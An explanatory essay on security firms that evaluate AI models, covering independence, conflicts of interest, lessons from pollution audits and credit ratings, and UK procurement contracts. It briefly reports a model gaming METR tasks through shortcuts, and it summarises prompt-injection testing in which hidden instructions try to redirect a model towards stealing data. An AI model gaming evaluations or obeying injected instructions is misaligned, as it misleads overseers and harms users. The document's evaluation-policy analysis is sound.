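# Security firms as contractors for AI safety evaluation: conflicts of interest, independence and procurement

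## What security firms test and what independence means

Governments and AI developers hire commercial security firms to test what an attacker could do with an AI model and how well the model's safeguards work. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop the model from helping an attacker. The work resembles penetration testing, an older practice in which a company pays outsiders to break into its own systems. The British government signed its first contracts of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic now bring in outside testers for their major models. Much of the argument about these firms concerns their independence, because the client is often the company whose model is being tested.

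OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Irregular, a security firm that tests models and also develops defences, had tested the model on three sets of hacking tasks, one of which includes attacks on simulated networks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, on an earlier OpenAI model, lists firewalls and file servers among the components of such networks. Irregular built the tasks, and OpenAI supplied the model and published the score, a 100% average success rate in network attack simulation, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card came out on release day, so Irregular must have had the model before the public did.

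OpenAI learned more from the harder tasks. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's testing was among the expert assessments OpenAI used to conclude that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which the company's own rules require the strictest safeguards.

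### Four kinds of work

Firms can sell task-building as a separate service. The simplest product is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model connects to a vulnerable server and must find a hidden string. A computer can grade the attempt by matching text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, outgrew such tasks. Most run only on Linux and consist of a few software containers that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and rarely any monitoring for the attacker to evade. A cyber range, which simulates a whole network, needs barriers between machines, several operating systems, working defensive tools and clues that are consistent across the network. It also measures whether the attacker achieved some effect, such as extracting data. A client who buys a range receives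 a working environment. On its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security firm SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios with known routes to the goal, custom scenarios on request, and hosting.

Security firms interpret a model's test results as well as scoring them. When Irregular tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, it reported that the model sometimes identified the right path and then failed to take it, which a success rate would not show. Testers also make choices that can change the scores considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples. In one AISI range, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks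 that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts. An evaluator who had a reason to prefer one answer could have reached it through such choices with little or no dishonesty.

Firms also test safeguards by trying to get past protections that the developer has left on. Gray Swan, which sells automated attack tools and evaluations, used a benchmark of 1,810 attacks to test whether malicious instructions hidden in outside content could redirect Astra towards harmful acts such as stealing data. OpenAI reports in the system card that the estimated success rate was 8.5% given 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A client can also get the successful attacks themselves, which it needs to repair its safeguards.

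That work can extend into advice on defences, where the product is a design or a list of repairs. In June 2025, Irregular and Anthropic published a joint paper on using specialised computing hardware and software to protect users' data and a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Attacking and advising overlap in practice. OpenAI describes hiring red-teaming organisations, whose staff play the attacker, both to evaluate its safeguards and to improve them.

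Buyers go to outside firms for this work mostly because the skills are scarce. Ghanem says good ranges are in short supply because the people who could build them are busy defending the real networks that ranges imitate, which he thinks is probably the right use of their time. Most existing ranges are for training people or date from an earlier generation of AI. Buyers also have to keep returning to these firms because tasks become too easy as models improve. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag set because recent models solve nearly all of it, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* gives the same reason for moving to longer scenarios.

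Security evaluations are kept secret for three reasons. First, players of public hacking contests post their solutions online, where a model may pick them up in training or find them during the test, so OpenAI recommends private or newly built tasks. Second, unreleased models are trade secrets. Third, the results can be dangerous, as when Astra found previously unknown flaws in products then in use. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the work. Even private tasks may end up in training data, because developers often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

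### Who commissions, pays, runs, owns and publishes

"Third-party testing" can describe very different arrangements, so it helps to ask of any engagement who commissioned the test, who paid for it, who ran it, who owns the result, and who may publish it.

When OpenAI is the client, it asks for the evaluation and offers to pay for it, in money or in free use of its models, though some evaluators decline payment. The firm runs the test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which prints excerpts from its agreements, is the best evidence on who owns the results and who controls publication. Under these agreements, the supplier either retains the right to use its own work for non-commercial research or receives that right back from OpenAI under licence, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work in some contracts. The supplier's work product and the terms of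 the agreement both count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the supplier needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI describes this review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists Irregular's GPT-5 assessment among the work published after review. But the printed clause does not state the grounds on which OpenAI may or may not refuse approval. Under such an arrangement, the only one of the five roles the firm holds securely is running the test, and the developer holds or controls most of the rest.

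Who publishes the results affects what readers learn, even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI's system card lists browsers among the targets that Astra attacked successfully. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's own account, adds that the test configuration had switched off the browser's content sandbox, a barrier that confines hostile code, so an attacker would need a further exploit under ordinary settings. OpenAI left out this detail and kept only the general statement that no attack succeeded against fully hardened targets. The omission makes OpenAI's version, if anything, more alarming than Irregular's, although most people would expect a developer to make its results look less alarming.

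When a government is the client, the work is divided among more parties. AISI decides what it wants to measure, and its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the legal buyer in its contracts. SpecterOps designed and built ranges that AISI, in a statement on the firm's sales page, calls "foundational" to its research on multi-step attacks. Who owns a commissioned range depends on the contract. AISI runs the tests itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results for an Anthropic model from April 2026, on capture-the-flag tasks and simulated multi-step attacks, under the institute's own name. Because the security firm builds the range but doesn't run the tests, any bias on its part would have to enter through the design of the network.

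An evaluation could easily involve five separate parties, though neither of these cases does. A regulator might order a test that the industry funds through a levy and a security firm runs, while the developer keeps the data and a standards body publishes the verdict.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, and the distinction carries over well to AI testing. Evaluators are independent in fact when no interest in the outcome influences what they test, how they interpret the results or what they report. They are independent in appearance when an informed outsider who knew all their ties to the other parties would see no good reason to doubt their independence in fact. Because independence in fact is a state of mind that nobody can inspect, rules tend to address appearance, by limiting ties or requiring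 their disclosure. Brundage and colleagues apply the appearance standard when they call a client's fees "material" if people could reasonably see them as a threat to the auditor's independence.

In its report on the Astra engagement, Irregular thanked OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security", which is unusual for an inspector and makes the firm appear somewhat less independent. The report also concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. That conclusion is some evidence of independence in fact, but it is weak evidence, because OpenAI was itself announcing that the model had reached its highest level of cyber capability and had no obvious reason to resist the finding. A finding that the client disliked would be a better test of independence.

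Security firms use "independent" loosely. SpecterOps calls its ranges a "neutral, independently operated proving ground" with no bias towards any vendor. A firm could meet that standard by treating competing developers' models equally, even if it depended on developers as a group for its income.

### Where conflicts of interest come from

A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could bias what an evaluator tests, finds or reports, whether or not it actually does. *Frontier AI Auditing* has the fullest treatment of such conflicts in AI testing, but several of its many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably gain from more demand for audits.

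**Dependence on the client's fees.** OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on results. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not enough, since an evaluator may still believe that the next job, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding. Irregular has tested models from at least five OpenAI releases, from o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 to Astra. That amounts to dependence only if OpenAI provides a large share of the firm's revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues doubt whether those limits can apply to a specialist firm, because so few companies build frontier models, and they suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

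**Self-review.** An evaluator is badly placed to judge something it designed, built or advised on. If Anthropic adopted the protections for model weights that it and Irregular described, then hired Irregular to test them, Irregular would be evaluating its own design. Nothing indicates that this has happened, but it is possible when one firm sells both advice and testing. Financial auditors face limits on what else they can sell to the companies they audit for the same reason.

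SpecterOps offers ranges both to government agencies assessing whether a model is a threat and to the companies that build the models. Irregular also works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). One danger is commercial, since a firm may hesitate to build one client a test that embarrasses another. Another is leakage, since a developer that could buy a range closely resembling the government's could practise on it.

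A venture fund with stakes in both a developer and its tester would profit if a clean report helped the developer's sales, regardless of the contract between the two firms. Individuals can have the same conflict on a smaller scale. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and former employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares at short notice. Excluding everyone who holds shares might leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the developer and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

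Staff who move between AI developers and testing firms can have conflicts of interest. A tester who recently left a developer's safety team may end up judging former colleagues' work, and one who hopes to join that team has a reason to be lenient. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period. Where that would leave too few qualified testers, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent employees a narrow technical task under someone else's lead. They concede that the lead auditor could then be a front for the subcontractor who does the real work.

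### Independence, competence and access

An evaluator's independence is separate from its competence and its access. A university group that takes no money from developers may be fully independent but have access only to the public version of a model, with its filters in place. A first-rate penetration-testing firm may never have had access to an unreleased model. A developer's own security staff have the deepest access of anyone, but Brundage and colleagues don't count them as independent auditors, even when the company describes its internal audit team as independent.

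Incompetence is the easiest of these failings to miss. In a capability test, an evaluator that gives the model poor tools or too small a budget gets a low score, which makes the model look safe. OpenAI calls avoidable weakness of this kind "a measurement failure", and removing every conflict of interest would not correct it.

Access is harder to separate from independence, since the developer usually grants it. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release, and the answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks". Brundage and colleagues say evaluators usually get a few weeks at most and often only days, and describe today's evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. Evaluators who take no fee have this problem too, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to share the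 next model.

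## Before 2023: what other paid inspection markets showed

Factories, listed companies and bond issuers were choosing and paying their own inspectors long before AI developers did. In most of these markets, nobody can check the inspector's findings against the truth. Researchers could in Gujarat, India, because a second team measured the same pollution at the same factories. Their experiment is the strongest evidence on what happens when clients no longer choose and pay their inspectors.

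### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured emissions, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

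For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The trial covered all 473 plants that had to use private auditors in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. A lottery put 233 plants under the new arrangement for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

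The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. They measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
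- **Incentive pay, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

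Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also visited plants under the old system, without telling the auditors or the regulator. About 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants had falsely shown a pollutant to be within the legal limit. The discrepancy was largest for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

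The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it audited a plant under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The gap between each audit reading and its back-check gives weaker evidence in the same direction. By that measure, the new system removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting overall, but the estimate from firms working under both systems was smaller and not statistically significant.

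Plants also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

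The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants far above it. These plants were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour where plants expected a penalty.

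### What the experiment could not separate

The new system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would weigh the risk of back-checks against the business that a reputation for leniency brings.

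Incentive pay is a partial exception, because it started a year later. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result, since the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time.

The regulator then adopted only some of the package. Its leadership approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and expert back-checks in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and the first two changes did not take effect until January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funded the evaluation, found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone back to the plants. *Strengthening third-party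 audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong, is more positive. It says the regulator "integrated the tested reforms into its strategy" and that software now assigns the auditors. Both accounts can be accurate, but the experiment tested a system with back-checks, so nobody knows how much of the 80% improvement would remain without them.

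The state governments of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing, partly because neither state had an existing body of private auditors to reform. India's 2025 national rules provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for exam candidates. The rules also bar auditors from projects with which they or their firms have personal, financial or professional links, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

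### Company auditors after Enron

The United States took a different approach to company accounts. It let companies keep hiring their own auditors but restricted what other work those auditors could do for them. Congress introduced these restrictions in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, in response to the collapse of Enron, an energy company, in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it.

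The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling certain services to the public companies they audit. According to a textbook on Pressbooks, these include bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing, investment advice and legal work. Most of these bans are meant to prevent auditors from reviewing their own work. The lead partner and the reviewing partner must also leave the account after five years.

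However, a company can keep the same audit firm. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change firms, but Congress only ordered a study. Gujarat had already gone further with its three-year limit, and its auditors still misreported. A new auditor there depended on the plants for work just as the previous one had, so rotation may achieve little unless someone else does the hiring.

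The Act's largest structural change was to create an outside regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Audit firms had previously overseen one another through their profession. According to Saylor Academy's *More on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, the Board registers and inspects audit firms and enforces the rules. It can also fine them. Inspection gives auditors some reason to fear doing a bad audit, as the back-checks did in Gujarat, but the company under audit still pays them.

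Researchers disagree about whether selling consultancy lowers the quality of an audit. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of managing their reported profits. Also in 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link, among financially distressed companies, between such fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that the client might fail. The two teams used different signs of a poor audit, and neither could check them against what a correct audit would have concluded. Companies also choose how much consultancy to buy, and those that buy a lot may differ in other ways. The case for the bans therefore rests more on the concern that auditors may not be impartial when reviewing their own firm's work than on a measured effect.

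Some psychologists doubt that rules about money are enough. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of this view, since the same firms became more accurate when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, and a security firm that works alongside a developer's staff through successive model releases may form much closer ties.

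### Credit ratings and the problem of shopping

When a company issues bonds, it usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. The company can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and buy only the most favourable rating, a practice called rating shopping. This can bias the published ratings even if every agency is honest, because the less favourable opinions are never published.

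Direct proof of ratings shopping would require the ratings that issuers obtained and discarded, which outsiders seldom see. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer indirect evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of loans or other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is good evidence that fees affect ratings, though the agencies' own leniency could produce the same pattern without any shopping.

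In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An agency that already has its fee loses less if the issuer dislikes the rating, although it can still lose the next job. OpenAI's policy of never making payment depend on results protects its evaluators in the same way, but they can still lose future work.

Payment rules don't stop a developer that controls publication from commissioning several private evaluations and releasing only the most flattering one. Readers would have no way of knowing about the others. A public register that lists every evaluation a developer commissions, before the results are known, would address this more directly than any rule about fees.

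### Card assessors and accredited hackers

In the security industry, too, some companies pay the firms that inspect them. The major card companies founded a council in 2006 that sets security rules for businesses handling card payments and approves firms to assess compliance. A large merchant hires and pays one of these firms to carry out the assessment that the merchant needs to pass.

A breach at the American retailer Target shows how hard it can be to establish blame afterwards. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the company, which said it had passed its assessment that September. Two banks sued Target and the security firm Trustwave, alleging that Trustwave had assessed Target and missed serious weaknesses. Trustwave's chief executive denied that Target had outsourced its data security to the firm. The banks soon dropped their claims, so no court ruled on the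 quality of the assessment. The breach alone didn't prove that the assessment was poor, because a merchant can meet the rules on the day of an assessment and break them a month later, or meet them all and still lose to a skilled attacker.

Accreditation of penetration testers is mostly about competence. CREST, a non-profit membership body, reviews testing companies' procedures and sets demanding exams for individual testers. CHECK, a scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, approves companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure, and requires them to use suitably qualified staff.

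Neither scheme routinely sends a second team to find out what the first one missed, and under both the client still chooses and pays the tester. Gujarat's auditors also had to hold degrees in relevant subjects and renew their certification, but these requirements did not keep them honest. Accreditation can help a buyer avoid incompetent firms, but it is not proof of independence.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

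The finding that applies most readily to other markets is that the same firms reported differently when the plant stopped choosing and paying them. That mechanism is not specific to pollution. A security firm that wants a developer's next contract has a similar reason to be lenient, even if its staff are less brazen than auditors who never took the measurements. The effect on emissions probably carries over too, in that an accurate report will do more good if somebody can use it to impose a penalty or delay a release.

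J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the Gujarat reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues, however, warn in their paper that the findings may not apply to other sectors. Their caution seems warranted for AI, because those reforms relied on conditions that AI evaluation mostly lacks.

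One of these was a large market, in which 42 audit firms took part in the first year, with hundreds of plants between them. There are so few frontier developers that a security firm assigned to one by lottery would still expect to deal with it again, perhaps by selling it advice or defensive products. Proposals to assign or pay AI evaluators centrally would therefore need to limit those sales too. Yearly lotteries might also waste effort, since evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where such start-up costs are high.

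Having few evaluators could make reports more reliable, because a well-known firm has more to lose from a bad one. But Duflo and colleagues point out that, without oversight, reputation has not kept reporting reliable even in very concentrated American markets.

AI evaluation also has no settled standard for a correct result. A back-check worked because two teams could put similar instruments in the same chimney and expect similar numbers. Two honest evaluators of an AI model can get very different scores if they choose different budgets or scoring rules, so a difference between their scores would not by itself show that either was biased.

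The likely direction of the bias is also less obvious. Every plant in Gujarat wanted a low reading, whereas a developer may want a low score for danger but can also use a high score in hacking to advertise the model to customers who buy it for defence.

A second team could still do a narrower recheck by rerunning the same tasks on the same version of the model with the same tools and budget, then reading the records of each attempt to see whether the first team had scored it properly. This would catch invented or badly graded results, but someone independent would need to review separately whether the evaluator had chosen easy tasks or too small a budget.

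The last difference is that later events rarely expose a bad AI evaluation. Bonds default and companies restate their accounts, which eventually gives investors some idea of whose judgement was poor. If testers miss a dangerous ability in a model, an attacker may never use it, and the developer may replace the model within months. If an attack happens, investigators may struggle to tell which model helped, and the evaluator can say, as a card assessor could, that the safeguards changed after the test. An evaluator who exaggerates the danger is even harder to catch, because the developer will probably tighten its safeguards, and then nobody can tell whether they prevented the predicted attack or it would never have happened anyway.

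## 2023 to 2026: the British government's evaluation contracts

When the British government commissions an evaluation, the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. This avoids the arrangement that made Gujarat's audits unreliable, but the government must still decide how to pick its suppliers and what to trust them to do. It began hiring security firms for evaluations in July 2023 through its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became AISI that November. DSIT, the legal buyer, announces its contracts on two official websites, Contracts Finder, which lists small and large contracts, and Find a Tender, which lists those above a legal threshold. Some contracts therefore appear on both.

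The table draws on those notices and covers evaluations and closely related work. In a direct award, DSIT gave the contract to one supplier without competition. A framework call-off is a purchase on terms already agreed with one or more suppliers. "Purchasing system" means a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list of approved suppliers that new suppliers can join at any time.

| Supplier | Dates | Value | Procedure given | Deliverable |
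|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July–21 Aug 2023 | £164,700 | Framework call-off | Cyber evaluations |
| Trail of Bits | 4–18 Sept 2023 | £88,000 | Framework call-off | Cyber evaluations |
| Faculty | Signed 5 Sept 2023 | £487,325 | Direct award, only supplier | AI safety research |
| Trail of Bits | 18 Sept–30 Oct 2023 | £406,100 | Framework call-off on one site; direct award, only supplier, on the other | Cyber evaluations |
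| Trail of Bits | 1 Jan–1 Apr 2024 | £255,600 | Direct award, only supplier | Safeguards evaluation |
| Faculty | 11 Jan–11 Apr 2024 | £1,054,475 | Direct award | Research on jailbreaking, spear-phishing, biological data and multimodal models |
| Gryphon Scientific | Signed 23 Jan 2024 | £267,618 | Direct award, only supplier | Analysis and research |
| Gray Swan | 29 Jan–25 Mar 2024 | £128,770 | Direct award | Safeguards research and measurement of hacking ability |
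| Pattern Labs | 1 Feb–25 Apr 2024 | £195,434, later £293,151 | Direct award, only supplier | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice |
| Turing Innovations | Signed 12 Mar 2024 | £160,750 | Direct award, only supplier | Red teaming with human experts |
| Gray Swan | 28 June–27 Oct 2024 | £440,000 | Purchasing system | Private capture-the-flag tasks; tests of AI agents' safeguards |
| Pattern Labs | 17 Sept 2024–16 June 2025 | £459,000 | Purchasing system | Evaluation plan, evaluations and advice |
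| Pattern Labs | 17 Sept 2024–16 June 2025 | £459,875 | Purchasing system | New attacks on AI systems and defences against them |
| Smarter Society | 21 Oct 2024–31 Mar 2025 | £2,300,000 | Purchasing system | Administration of a fund for outside evaluations |
| Faculty | 11 Nov 2024–31 Mar 2025 | £298,630 | Purchasing system | Map of safeguards and possible attacks |
| Rethink Priorities | 3 Dec 2024–30 Sept 2025 | £545,000 | Purchasing system | Private capture-the-flag tasks |
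| Capgemini | 19 Dec 2024–31 Mar 2025 | £1,875,000 | Purchasing system | Help with contracting evaluation builders |
| Hack The Box | 2 Jan–30 June 2025 | £590,500 | Purchasing system | Cyber range: critical infrastructure |
| SpecOpsInc | 13 Mar–30 Apr 2025 | £999,600 | Purchasing system | Cyber range: company network |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Signed 1 July 2025 | £5,000,000 | Purchasing system, 18 tenders | Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy |
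| RAND Europe | 5 Jan–6 July 2026 | £348,959 | Purchasing system | Methods for monitoring AI risks to infrastructure |

### Trail of Bits and the only-supplier rule

Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, won the taskforce's first contracts for cyber evaluations. According to DSIT (2023), the first was worth £164,700 and lasted four weeks, and the second was worth £88,000 and lasted two. The third began on the day the second ended and lasted six weeks, for £406,100. DSIT described all three in the same words, as the development of structured evaluations of cyber capabilities. Together they cost £658,800 over 14 weeks.

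Public buyers in Britain normally have to advertise contracts as large as the third one. DSIT relied on an exception in regulation 32 of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which let a buyer skip competition if, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. The award notice, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), attributed a "unique capability" to Trail of Bits without saying what it was. DSIT's explanation also did not address the exception's two other conditions, that there was no reasonable alternative and that the buyer had not caused the lack of competition by defining the work too narrowly.

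The sequence of contracts weakens the claim somewhat. DSIT titled the third one "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", which suggests it saw the work as stages of one programme. A firm that has done the first stage will usually know the work better than any rival. By September, Trail of Bits may well have been the only firm that could continue without a delay, but that would have been partly a result of the July award. It doesn't show that no other firm could have started the work in July. Buying in short stages also had an innocent reason, since a new taskforce could drop a disappointing supplier after four weeks.

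The price is hard to judge for the same reason. It rose from about £41,000 a week in the first contract to about £68,000 in the third, which may have needed a larger team. DSIT listed price as the award criterion but received only one tender, so it had no competing bid to compare with.

DSIT gave contradictory descriptions of the procedure it used to award the £406,100 contract. On Contracts Finder, DSIT (2023) called the contract a framework call-off, which would not have needed the only-supplier exception. On Find a Tender, the department cited that exception but also selected an option stating that the purchase fell outside the regulations altogether.

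The most likely explanation is clerical error, because DSIT filled in many of these forms carelessly. *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (DSIT, 2024), the notice for Trail of Bits' £255,600 safeguards contract, lists the department as a regional or local authority. DSIT (2024) titled a notice for biology evaluations "235084". In 2025 it also used the "outside the regulations" option for a contract that had attracted 18 tenders. The labels are therefore weak evidence of anything, including impropriety. DSIT (2024) described at least the safeguards contract consistently, labelling it a direct award on Contracts Finder and giving the only-supplier reason on Find a Tender. The first two contracts of 2023 were probably direct awards as well, but DSIT described their procedure on Contracts Finder only with the framework label.

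### The direct awards of early 2024

DSIT's claim that only one supplier could do the work became routine. It had already made this claim for Faculty, a London AI company, in *AI Safety Research Services* (2023). It used the same wording, apart from the company name, for Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024), and again for Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of the Alan Turing Institute, in *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. The Turing contract appeared on Find a Tender only because a later change raised its value above the threshold.

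DSIT gave the same justification for its contract with Pattern Labs, which later renamed itself Irregular, in *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). The contract overlapped in time, and at least partly in subject, with three others. Trail of Bits was evaluating safeguards, and Gray Swan was working on "Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement" (DSIT, 2024). Faculty's contract included a "jailbreaking pipeline" (DSIT, 2024), presumably a system for producing prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The four contracts totalled about £1.7 million. If Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs were each the only firm able to do their part, those parts must have been quite different from each other and from Gray Swan's and Faculty's work. DSIT described each contract in only a line or so, which is too little to tell whether they were.

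On 8 April 2024, DSIT (2024) also raised the value of Pattern Labs' contract from £195,434 to £293,151 and moved its end date to 25 April. The increase was exactly 50%. Regulation 72 of the same 2015 rules allowed a buyer to add necessary services from an existing supplier without a new competition if changing supplier was impractical and the price rose by no more than 50%, so DSIT may have bought as much extra work as the rule permitted.

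However, extending the contract at its original weekly rate could produce the same figure. Pattern Labs' amended contract lasted exactly 12 weeks. If DSIT had originally planned eight weeks, the length of Gray Swan's contract that winter, four more at the same rate would have added exactly 50%. The eight weeks are a guess, because DSIT removed the original end date when it amended the notice. DSIT appears to have priced another extension in this way. It gave Avella Security, a security consultancy, a three-month contract worth £98,736 (DSIT, 2025). Stotles' *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)*, an entry in a commercial procurement database, puts the amended value at £164,560, exactly the price of five months at the original rate. The ceiling may still have determined when Pattern Labs' extension had to stop.

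### For and against direct award

Speed was probably the main attraction in 2023, although DSIT did not give it as a reason. The government was due to host an international AI Safety Summit on 1 November, and Trail of Bits' third contract ended two days before. For DSIT's security evaluation contracts in 2024 and early 2025, work started seven to fifteen weeks after the closing date, on top of the time needed to write the tender and receive bids. A competition at the slower end of that range would have taken up all the time before the summit.

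A second argument is that capable firms were scarce, which is more plausible for 2023 than for later years because few firms had then tested language models for hacking ability. The 18 tenders in 2025 don't show that there were 18 capable firms in 2023, or even that all 18 bidders were capable in 2025. But DSIT could have found out how many firms were interested by asking. The template for its RM6200 order forms dates from 2020, so the purchasing system for AI very likely existed when the taskforce made its first awards.

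By January 2024 the summit was over and speed was a weaker reason to award contracts directly, although AISI was new and still had few evaluations of its own. An institute that wants to test models as developers release them can't always wait four months for a supplier. A short direct award followed by a competition for the larger contract is a reasonable compromise, and it is roughly what DSIT later did with Gray Swan and Pattern Labs.

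The main drawback is dependence on the supplier. A buyer that believes only one firm can do the work will find it hard to reject that firm over a conflict of interest. This was a practical concern with Pattern Labs. PublicTechnology reported that the firm's website advertised protection against misuse and theft to AI laboratories. DSIT could still have hired the firm and managed the conflict, for example by keeping it away from tests of its own clients, but the department would have had more leverage with a second supplier available.

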